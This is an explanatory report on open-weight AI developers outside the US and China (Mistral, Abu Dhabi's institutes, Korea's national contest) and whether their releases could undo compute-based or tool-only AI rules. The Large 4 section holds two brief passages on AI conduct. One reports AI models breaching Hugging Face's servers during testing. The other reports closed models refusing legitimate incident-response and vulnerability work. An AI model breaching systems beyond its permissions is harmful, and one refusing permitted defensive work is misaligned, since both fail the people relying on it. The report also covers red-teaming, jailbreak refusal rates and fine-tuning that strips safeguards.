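# Open-weight AI developers outside the United States and China, and whether tool-only rules would reach them

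## What open weights and tool-only rules are, and how one could undo the other

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can download the weights, run the model and alter it. The best-known examples come from companies in the United States and China, but developers in France, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and elsewhere publish weights too.

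In a separate debate about which kinds of AI should be built, some researchers and campaigners want to permit AI tools, which do bounded work under human direction, and forbid general systems that pursue goals on their own. A tool-only regime is a set of such rules, in one country or many. No country has adopted one.

Open weights could undo such a regime. Suppose the United States and China both banned general autonomous systems, and a laboratory in a third country trained one anyway and put the weights online. People in both countries could then download what their own developers may not build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants a halt to the most advanced AI work. It estimates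 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. It also estimates that, without global enforcement, the next closest developer would undo an agreement between the two powers, "likely in a couple of years".

### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A person writes a conventional program as a list of instructions, whereas a language model's behavior comes from weights set in training. A computer runs the model on a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the real token, and shifts the weights a little so that the prediction would have been better. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why a model made a particular choice.

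The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of weights and the number of training tokens, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those the rule counts only the weights used, called active parameters. Running the finished model, called inference, takes about two operations per active parameter per token, or about 200 billion per token in this example. Training at this scale therefore needs thousands of specialised chips, while running the model may need very few. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by Scher and colleagues' figures, and it fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

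Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further. Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training on chosen examples, and it usually takes a tiny share of the original compute. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, and outsiders who hold the weights can use it to remove those refusals. In distillation, a developer copies a strong model's abilities by training a second, usually smaller, model to reproduce its outputs. This does not strictly require the strong model's weights, but once they are published, no company can cut off access to its outputs.

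Developers use the word "open" loosely. An open-weight model is any model whose weights people can download, whatever the licence allows them to do with it. Meta's Llama models, for example, came under Meta's own licence, which required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. "Open source" is stricter. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires freedom to use, study, change and share the system for any purpose, along with the code and a detailed description of the training data, though not the data itself. A fully open model, such as the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, comes with its data as well as its code, methods and weights. Published weights alone are enough to give strangers a forbidden model, and full openness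 also shows them how it was made, so someone with more chips could repeat the process at a larger scale.

A company that serves a model from its own data centres can patch it, block a user or switch it off. Once the company publishes the weights, it loses that control, because every download is a complete copy and copies cost almost nothing to make or send abroad. A court can later order the developer to stop distributing the files, and the main download sites can delete them. These steps deter casual users but do little about people who already have a copy. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) has a section on "stronger safeguards for irreversible release" in its chapter on gaps.

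### Where a tool ends and an agent begins

The fullest attempt to draw this line is *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The essay, which reached its present form in March 2025, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Its *Appendixes* give a test for each property. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, "or can easily be made to". It is strongly general if it has a wide scope, handles tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and can learn new ones. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

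Under this scheme, the strictest rules apply only to systems that are autonomous, general and expert. A system that lacks any one of these traits is considered manageable. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is expert but narrow. GPT-4 counts as general but neither autonomous nor expert.

Autonomy is easy to add to a language model. The model alone only produces text, but a programmer can make it an agent by writing software that gives it a goal, carries out the action it proposes (a web search, a command on a computer), returns the result and asks for the next step. The same weights can therefore serve as a tool in one program and an agent in another. The phrase "can easily be made to" covers this case, so how the rules treat an open-weight model depends on what a stranger could turn it into. The essay's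 chapter *How to not build AGI* accordingly gives open-weight models no exemption and tells regulators to assume that users will strip out any safeguard they can. Its rules for systems strong in all three properties require a kill switch that nobody can remove. No developer can promise that for published weights, so the requirement amounts to a ban on releasing such systems openly.

### Three proposals and their thresholds

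MIRI's draft treaty is the strictest of the three. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. Groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, could operate only in monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The treaty would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable. Existing models would stay in use, and the treaty would explicitly exempt application-specific work such as self-driving cars. Some public models already exceed the 10^24 limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft therefore classifies new general models by training compute, regardless of how autonomous they are.

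Keep the Future Human sets its hard limits much higher, at 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model. Below those limits, a system strong in all three properties would need a regulator's approval before training, and its makers would be strictly liable, meaning responsible for harm even if they were not at fault. Aguirre hopes companies would then choose not to build one.

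The proposal also closes an obvious loophole, at least in principle, by counting the compute used to train earlier models. A fine-tuned model's total includes the training compute of the model it started from, and a distilled model's total includes that of its teacher. Suppose a laboratory uses 10^23 FLOP to train a small model on the answers of one that took 2 × 10^25. The small model's official total is 2.01 × 10^25, about twice the proposal's reporting threshold of 10^25, although the laboratory's own run used only a hundredth of that threshold. Enforcing this rule depends on knowing where the training data came from, and a developer outside the regime would have no duty to disclose it.

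The third plan comes from the British non-profit ControlAI. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) for 20 years, first through national law and then through international institutions. ControlAI's separate brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes a licence for training above 10^25 FLOP and another for data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second, roughly a hundred H100s. It would also ban four kinds of AI at any size: AI that surpasses humans at general tasks, AI for which nobody can make a safety case, AI that can escape its designated environment, and AI that improves other AI. The last ban could cover much current practice, since developers routinely use one model to write code or training data for the next.

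| Proposal | What it forbids outright | What it permits under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | New training above 10^24 FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP; more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place |
| Keep the Future Human | Training above 10^27 FLOP; running above 10^20 FLOP per second | Systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, with prior approval; reporting above 10^25 FLOP |
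| ControlAI | Four capabilities, at any size | Training above 10^25 FLOP; data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second |

The two outright limits on training differ by a factor of a thousand, so the same foreign model could clearly breach one and fall well within the other. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed other treaty proposals, whose first thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The EU presumes systemic risk at the top of that range.

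Any fixed compute limit also becomes outdated. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. Regulators could lower the limits to keep up, but the same trend would help a modest laboratory abroad.

Legislators have so far preferred to define banned AI systems by what they can do. Sanders and Casar's September 2026 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes an American bill that would ban systems that match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The wording about easy modification matters most for open weights, because anyone can try to modify a published model. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had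 rules in place. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it was unlikely to pass Congress. A British bill that ControlAI drafted is also unlikely to pass, because private members' bills rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains.

### Doubts about the rules themselves

Published weights let researchers study the inside of a model, which a paid online service rarely allows. A small company can build on the model without depending on a rival's prices, and a security team can test its defences on machines that send no data outside the organisation. The essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that someone with a full model can do far more than someone who reaches it through a restricted service. Rules that confine full access to a few organisations would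 therefore create a gap in power that the essay considers unsustainable.

MIRI shares the fear of concentrated power but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that, on the present course, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, and that the remedy is for nobody to build one. If a halt did not hold, the case for open weights would be stronger, because the rules would restrict only the developers who obeyed them.

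Other critics doubt that the rules are workable or needed. The Marketing AI Institute reports that Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. If no one could, a ban that lifts on proof of safety would need an approved institution to build it, under governments that already command armies and police. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people can keep AI under control as a tool without drastic intervention.

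Supporters concede some of the technical weaknesses. Aguirre accepts that compute is a very imperfect proxy for capability and that better algorithms could make the caps irrelevant. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework concentrates on preventing training, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control its operation, by more invasive means. Governments would face this problem if a foreign developer released such a model's weights.

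### What an outside release would need

For a release abroad to defeat a tool-only regime, six conditions must hold together:

1. A developer capable of training such a model works outside the regime.
2. Its model crosses the forbidden line, whether the rules draw that line by compute or by capability.
3. People can use the model, which means that they can find chips to run it and that no licence stops them in practice.
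4. The law where the developer works permits the release.
5. Nobody can cut off the developer's inputs, above all its chips.
6. The developer's government stays out of the regime, despite the export controls, sanctions and, in MIRI's *Summary* of its treaty, the cyber or military operations that members could use against a holdout's facilities.

The following sections test these conditions in turn, starting with the developers. Because all six must hold, the risk from any single developer can be smaller than it looks. If each condition had, for illustration, an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance of all six holding would be about 26%. But the regime fails if all six hold for even one developer. With five developers in unconnected circumstances, the chance that at least one meets all six would rise to about 78%. Real developers are connected, since many buy the same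 chips and answer to governments with the same allies, so the true figure would lie between 26% and 78%. The regime is also better protected when one condition fails for every developer at once, as the fifth would if chip exports stopped, than when several conditions each fail in only some countries.

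## Mistral and its open releases

Mistral AI, a Paris company, is the natural developer to check first because it has probably published the most capable open-weight model from outside the United States and China. It has also changed its approach to openness several times, so its past releases don't reliably predict what it would do with a model that foreign rules forbade.

### From Mistral 7B to Large 3

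Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly of Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. That September, the company released its first model, Mistral 7B, and published its roughly 7 billion weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use.

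The company then began to keep its best models for paying customers. In February 2024 it launched its first flagship, Mistral Large, as an online service and withheld the weights. It put all 123 billion weights of Large 2 online in July 2024 under a research licence, but businesses had to buy a separate licence. That October it kept the 3-billion-weight Ministral 3B proprietary, although anyone could already download Large 2, which was forty times larger. It also withheld the weights of its next major commercial model, Medium 3, released in May 2025.

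Mistral sells models that customers run on their own machines, so it gives them weights under contract even when it doesn't publish those weights. In January 2024 someone at an early customer leaked an older Mistral model, as Mensch confirmed at the time.

Mistral returned to full open-source licensing for its flagship with Large 3, released on 2 December 2025 (Mistral, 2025). The model has 675 billion weights, of which 41 billion are active for each token, and it came out under Apache 2.0 alongside three small models of 3, 8 and 14 billion weights. Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Nvidia's developer reference page *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*. According to TechCrunch's *Mistral closes in on Big AI rivals*, Large 3 had caught up with some important abilities of GPT-4o and Gemini 2, closed models that OpenAI and Google launched in 2024.

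| Model | Date | Weights | Could outsiders download it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7 billion | Yes |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Undisclosed | No |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | Yes, for research |
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | Undisclosed | No |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion (41 billion active) | Yes |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion (49 billion active) | Yes |

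By September 2026 Mistral had also opened its Medium line. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card*, an entry in a tracker of companies' policy documents, records a release under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. An earlier Mistral licence of this kind, the *Modified MIT License* (2025), excludes companies with monthly revenue above $20 million.

None of these models is fully open. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* lists no information about the data used for main training or fine-tuning. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, an outside audit, scored the company zero on disclosure of how it acquires data and quoted its policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Someone who downloads a Mistral model would still have to work out most of the training recipe to train the next one.

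Mistral also retires old models. It withdrew Large 2 from its own service in March 2025, and Mistral (2025) lists Large 3 as deprecated from 31 October 2026, with Large 4 as the replacement. These retirements affect customers who use Mistral's servers, but anyone who downloaded the weights still has them.

### What Large 4 is

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4, nicknamed "le Chonk", on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. The model takes in both images and text. It has 1 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active, although *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the active count as 52 billion. The difference of about 6% is too small to matter when comparing the model with a compute threshold.

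Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in its own European data centres. Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, told Nolan that the cluster was in France and drew 10 megawatts, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Mistral still needed American-designed chips, but it did not have to rent computers from an American cloud provider, which could have refused the job or reported it. MIRI's draft treaty would allow a cluster of this size to operate only under monitoring.

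Mistral described Large 4 as "open-weight" at the preview but had not yet released the weights. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) noted that Mistral's documentation listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon". Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, gave 27 October as the due date. The weights reached Hugging Face, the main download site for models, on 29 October.

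Mistral also published a quantised version, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, and Stanciuc reports that it runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips. This is plausible, because at half a byte per weight, a trillion weights fill about 500 gigabytes, and four B200s hold over 700. A B200 does roughly two and a half times as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so four count as about ten H100s. MIRI's treaty would require monitoring only above sixteen H100s. A small firm could therefore run Large 4 without crossing the strictest hardware limit anyone has proposed, and inspectors who looked only for large clusters would miss it.

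### Three weeks between preview and weights

Developers who intend to publish weights sometimes first offer the model through their own servers, where they can still withdraw it, and publish the weights only after testing. During Large 4's preview, Mistral said it was red-teaming the model, which means having testers attack it or try to misuse it. It described the testers as "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities" and gave them a version with less moderation and stronger cyber abilities. It did not name the authorities. Stanciuc notes that the company described its early testers only as governments and enterprises.

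Testing with the restraints loosened is sensible for open weights because it comes closer to the model a determined stranger will have after release. But the results Mistral chose to publish mostly concern how useful the model is. Mistral says it worked with security vendors to test how well the model reproduces and patches software flaws. Booz Allen, an American consultancy with large defence contracts, reported that the model found about as many of the flaws in its internal test as other leading models did, at an attractive cost. Early users asked for more control over how long the model reasons, and Mistral added two shorter modes. None of these findings measures how much the model would help an attacker.

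The timetable raises a further doubt. Mistral announced the red-teaming and the release month on the same day, before it could have known the results, and it seems not to have said what finding would have made it withhold the weights. It then trained the model for three more weeks with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback on the results. This raised the model's score on one coding test from 28% to 41%, so anyone who tested only the early preview tested a noticeably weaker model than the one released. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reported on 30 October that Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms group, intended to test the model in depth. By then, its testing could no longer influence the decision to publish.

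In Mistral's tests, the released model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, up from about 95% for the preview. Its rate was the highest among the open models that Mistral compared. China's Kimi K3 refused 94%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused only 51%. The requests were the cyber-related prompts in JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, two public sets of harmful requests, and AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks that take an agent several steps.

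At an average of 96.6%, about one request in thirty still gets through, and attackers can try again. If each rewording had an independent 3.4% chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. The percentage also describes the model as Mistral shipped it, and does not show how much fine-tuning would remove the refusals.

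Mistral also advertises that the model will do security work its closed rivals refuse. One test requires a model to reproduce a real vulnerability and then patch it. According to Mistral, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they decline, while Large 4's preview scored 82%. The company argues that defenders have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it, and that criminals already trick closed models into helping them. The argument is fair, and Nolan describes a case that supports it. In July, after OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's servers during testing, Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But reproducing a vulnerability is also an early step in exploiting one, and publishing the weights makes that ability available to attackers as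 well as defenders.

### What outsiders have checked

No independent safety evaluation of Large 4 appears to be public. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, has tested the model's abilities, including in cybersecurity, but a high score on those tests doesn't show whether its safeguards hold.

An older model did get an outside safety rating. *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, records an overall grade of "Very Good" on a French-language test of chat models that covers hazards such as hate, child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons. The grade is of limited use for judging open weights, because MLCommons tested the model together with a filter on its answers, and someone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out.

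Several large developers publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Mistral and fifteen other companies promised to publish one, but Mistral does not appear to have done so. Its policies place much of the responsibility for safety on users. According to ConductAtlas's summary, the Medium 3.5 model card makes organisations that deploy the open weights primarily responsible for safety measures. ConductAtlas's *Mistral AI Usage Policy* quotes a ban on creating malware and trying to get round safety filters. In practice, Mistral can enforce that ban only on its own service.

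Because the document is missing, an outsider cannot predict at what point, if any, Mistral would decide that a model was too dangerous to publish, though the company may still do safety work.

### Owners, customers and the business of free weights

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round by any European technology company, and Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) reports that it nearly doubled the company's value. Investors in the round bought at most about a seventh of the shares. Samsung Electronics led the round, with the American investor PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leads. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* that the Scaleup Europe Fund is the European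 Commission's.

Other public money came from the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and from Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which had led the previous round, invested again, as did several American venture firms and Nvidia, which also supplies Mistral's chips. Mistral's shareholders thus include governments that want a European supplier and companies that the US government could pressure.

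The funding announcement gives no revenue figure, but it reports more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC, and operations in 20 countries. The French armed forces ministry is also a customer, under a framework agreement it announced in January 2026.

It makes sense for Mistral to give away its main product because it sells many related services and tools. It rents out computing power, runs models for customers who don't want to run them themselves, and charges for agents and for tools that adapt a model to a company's own data. A bank can try the free weights on its own machines, without sending data outside, and then pay Mistral to customise them. Restrictive licences also bring in money by turning large commercial users into paying customers.

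Customers' fear of losing access to models helps Mistral's sales. Stock told Nolan that banks, manufacturers and other regulated customers ask above all for "business continuity". They had a recent example in June 2026, when an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for nearly three weeks. Stock also warned that Chinese models might come under export controls. He argued that once weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access".

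Under a tool-only regime, a government that asked Mistral to withhold the weights of its next model would be asking it to give up the feature its customers pay for. Before December 2025, however, Mistral kept its flagships closed when it thought it could sell access to them, and it might do the same with a model capable enough to break the rules. Mistral has since built its funding and marketing around open weights, so a return to closed flagships would hurt its business more now than in 2024, but nothing in its history rules one out.

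### The case that Mistral is too small to matter

Sceptics can point to the company's results. Nolan writes that its models have generally trailed the American laboratories' best systems. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) found that Large 4 could not rival the models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and named running costs as its biggest flaw. Artificial Analysis put the preview's cost per task at more than four times that of open models of similar ability. If Chinese developers already publish weights as good or better, another Mistral release adds little to what anyone can download.

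Mistral's reply is partly about efficiency. It says the finished model uses 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3, Z.ai's leading open model, and Stock presents the small training cluster as evidence that the company can do a lot with few resources. According to LeMagIT, Artificial Analysis's revised tests support Mistral's claims about cybersecurity but expose gaps in programming. Mistral also argues that customers need a model nobody can take away from them, and that it need not be the best in the world for that purpose.

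The sceptics are right that Chinese models are the stronger open alternative in today's market. A tool-only regime that included China would remove that alternative, changing Mistral's position even if its models didn't improve. The €3 billion round could also help Mistral improve them. At the price MIRI gives for H100s, about $31,000 each, the full sum would buy roughly 100,000, leaving nothing for buildings, power or staff. Even a quarter of it would buy 25,000, while Mistral's present cluster is equivalent to perhaps 9,500. The American companies would still be far ahead, but the rules would forbid models above a fixed line, which Mistral could cross without catching up to them.

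## Abu Dhabi's institutes and developers in Korea, Japan, Canada, Germany and Israel

Investors and customers fund Mistral, but governments pay for many of the other large open models from outside the United States and China. Abu Dhabi's government backs two laboratories that publish weights. South Korea's science ministry lends chips to competing teams and drops the ones it scores lowest. Developers in Japan, Canada, Germany and Israel also publish weights, though their largest open models are mostly older or smaller.

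### Falcon's turn to smaller models

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, briefly led the world in open-weight models. Its Falcon 40B topped Hugging Face's public ranking of open models soon after its release in May 2023. Falcon 180B followed in September, trained on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud. Hugging Face introduced it as the largest openly available language model, but TII's next releases were far smaller.

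| Falcon model | Date | Weights | Training tokens | Approximate training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | May 2023 | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Falcon 2 11B | May 2024 | 11 billion | 5.5 trillion | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| Falcon 3 7B | December 2024 | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | May 2025 | 34 billion | 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 |

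The last column gives training compute, estimated by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. By that rule, Falcon-H1 34B, TII's best model in 2025, took about as much compute to train as Falcon 180B, its best in 2023. Falcon-H1 34B has less than a fifth of the weights, but TII trained it on five times as many tokens.

The change makes sense given the cost of running a model as well as training it. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that a developer with a fixed training budget gets the best model by training on about 20 tokens per weight. Falcon 180B, at 19, is close to that ratio. But producing each token takes about 360 billion operations, and the model's weights fill about 360 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it needs at least five 80-gigabyte chips. A 34-billion-weight model needs about a fifth of the arithmetic and fits on one chip. Training it on over 500 tokens per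 weight is inefficient by DeepMind's measure, but an institute that gives models away and wants people to use them may well prefer the smaller model.

Falcon-H1's design also reduces the memory needed for long documents. Part of each layer keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of looking up every earlier token.

Competition pushed TII the same way. By April 2024 Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion weights, was clearly better than Falcon 180B and much cheaper to run. TII didn't respond with a larger model. Between 2023 and 2025 the largest American training runs grew more than tenfold, while TII's did not grow.

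### K2 Horizon

Abu Dhabi's other laboratory, the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), dates from May 2025 and belongs to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). In January 2026 it released K2 Think V2, a reasoning model with 70 billion weights, which MBZUAI (2026) presented as open from end to end. On 3 September it released six K2 Horizon models, the largest with 375 billion weights. MBZUAI calls this the largest fully open release in history.

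The flagship uses 23 billion of its weights for each token. According to *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, IFM's download page for a compressed version, the full model runs on one server with eight H200 chips. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the server has half the computing power at which MIRI's treaty would start requiring monitoring.

In IFM's own tests, the flagship came close to good Chinese open models at agentic work but fell well behind them in difficult science. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, it scored 70.2%, against 77.9% for GLM 5.2 from Z.ai and 80.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. On a test of using software tools in banking, it scored 34.0%, nearly level with GLM 5.2 and ahead of Luna's 31.1%. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, it scored 8.6%, against 20.9% for GLM 5.2. The comparison omits the strongest closed models of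 the time, such as Anthropic's Fable 5, so the phrase "competitive with closed frontier models" on the same page is generous. Still, autonomy matters most under a tool-only regime, and this model does best at agentic work.

Artificial Analysis gave K2 Horizon 375B a score of 47 on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of several abilities. The model's predecessor scored 30 points lower, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026).

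According to the technical report *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026), four of the six models share a body of 22 trillion training tokens. If the flagship is one of the four, its main training run took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than Falcon 180B's three years earlier. Better methods and data, rather than more compute, account for most of the gain in performance. However, the estimate leaves out the compute used to produce the roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens in IFM's training text. The model's official total could be much higher under the accounting rule in *Keep the Future Human*, which adds a teacher's training compute to its student's.

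IFM published the rest later than its launch suggested. Eric Xing, who founded the institute, told Reuters on launch day that the release included data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Abu Dhabi AI Institute Releases Fully Open-Source Models With Training Data, Code*, 2026). A day later, Cornelißen's *K2 Horizon* (2026) noted that the promised training data were still missing. IFM's download page said that the data, the training code and the intermediate checkpoints "will be released". By mid-November, Xing listed all of them as available, along with the training logs and the software used to produce the synthetic text.

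With all that, an outsider could repeat the work. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed would complete 3 × 10^24 operations in about three months, and the chips would cost $31 million at the price MIRI gives. Mistral's releases don't give newcomers this kind of help. The same openness would let regulators check what the model was trained on and how much compute it took.

### Who controls the two institutes

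TII is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, which the Abu Dhabi government founded in 2020 and still funds. The council's secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, also advises the president of the United Arab Emirates. IFM reports to MBZUAI, a university that the Abu Dhabi government founded in 2019. Xing is the university's president, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, chaired its board in 2025. The corporate partners on K2 Think V2 were Cerebras, an American chipmaker, and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

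Neither TII nor IFM has shareholders who need a return, so both can give their models away for as long as the government sees a benefit in prestige or influence. But the same government could also stop both, so their chances of making a forbidden release are closely linked. An American ban would also bind the people who work in IFM's Silicon Valley office, one of its three.

### Korea's elimination contest

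South Korea publishes more large models than any other country in this group. In June 2025 its Ministry of Science and ICT began a contest to build a national model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Teams receive state-funded chips, and the ministry eliminates some teams after each round.

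Naver, South Korea's main search company, had been the favourite, but the ministry eliminated it in January 2026, along with the games company NC's AI subsidiary. Naver had built the image-processing component of its entry with weights from Alibaba's Qwen, and the ministry ruled that this broke the requirement for an independently developed model. A start-up called Motif Technologies later took the vacant place.

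In August the ministry dropped Motif too and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*. The decision seemed odd because Motif 3 had the best benchmark score of the four. The ministry said the model ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China.

| Team | Model | Total weights | Intelligence Index | August result |
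|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | Not given | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 688 billion | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 31 | Advanced |

Motif asked for the detailed scores. It complained that the official formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG to about four, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The ministry had said when it announced the results that Motif did less well on usability. It now defended its criteria, which gave 25 of the 100 points to user testing, and said that the competing companies had agreed to them. Teams were also suspected of tuning their models to the benchmarks, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, according to 안 (2026),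 in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*.

Among the three survivors, the larger the model, the lower it scored. LG had more than tripled its model, from 236 billion weights to 750 billion, and still came last. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of its AI laboratory, told 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*, that small models could not close the gap with the global companies. He described the modest gain as a necessary stage on the way to a better one. He may be right, since a developer has to learn to train large models before it can train good ones. It also means that an assessor shouldn't infer a model's capability from its number of weights.

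Korean companies have learned to build big models quickly through the contest. SK Telecom made its previous model, with 519 billion weights, in about four months on limited hardware, as Digital Today reported in January, and the company plans to build one with a trillion, according to Money Today (2026). Upstage started its 250-billion-weight model from an older one, but *Solar Open2 250B* says only 2.3% of the new model's weights came from the older model and the rest started from random values. All three finalists' models are on Hugging Face.

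Each surviving team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026, a loan the ministry values at 40 billion won (about $30 million). If a team used every chip on a single training run for six months, at 35% of the chips' top speed, the run would use just over 10^25 FLOP. But teams spend much of their time on experiments and fine-tuning, so their main runs will be smaller.

### Korea's 4.7 trillion won plan

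The ministry has since decided that 1,000 chips per team are too few. From March 2027 it plans to put 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, into a separate frontier project, and companies would have to match the money. The public share alone is about what Mistral raised in September. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, breaks that share down into 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. The chip budget comes to about $290,000 per chip, so it presumably also pays for servers, networking and perhaps buildings.

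A Rubin chip does very roughly 4 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, four times as many as an H100. Running at 35% of top speed, 10,000 of them would complete about 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. That is over thirty times the estimate for K2 Horizon's flagship. Training partly in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek does, would raise the total further.

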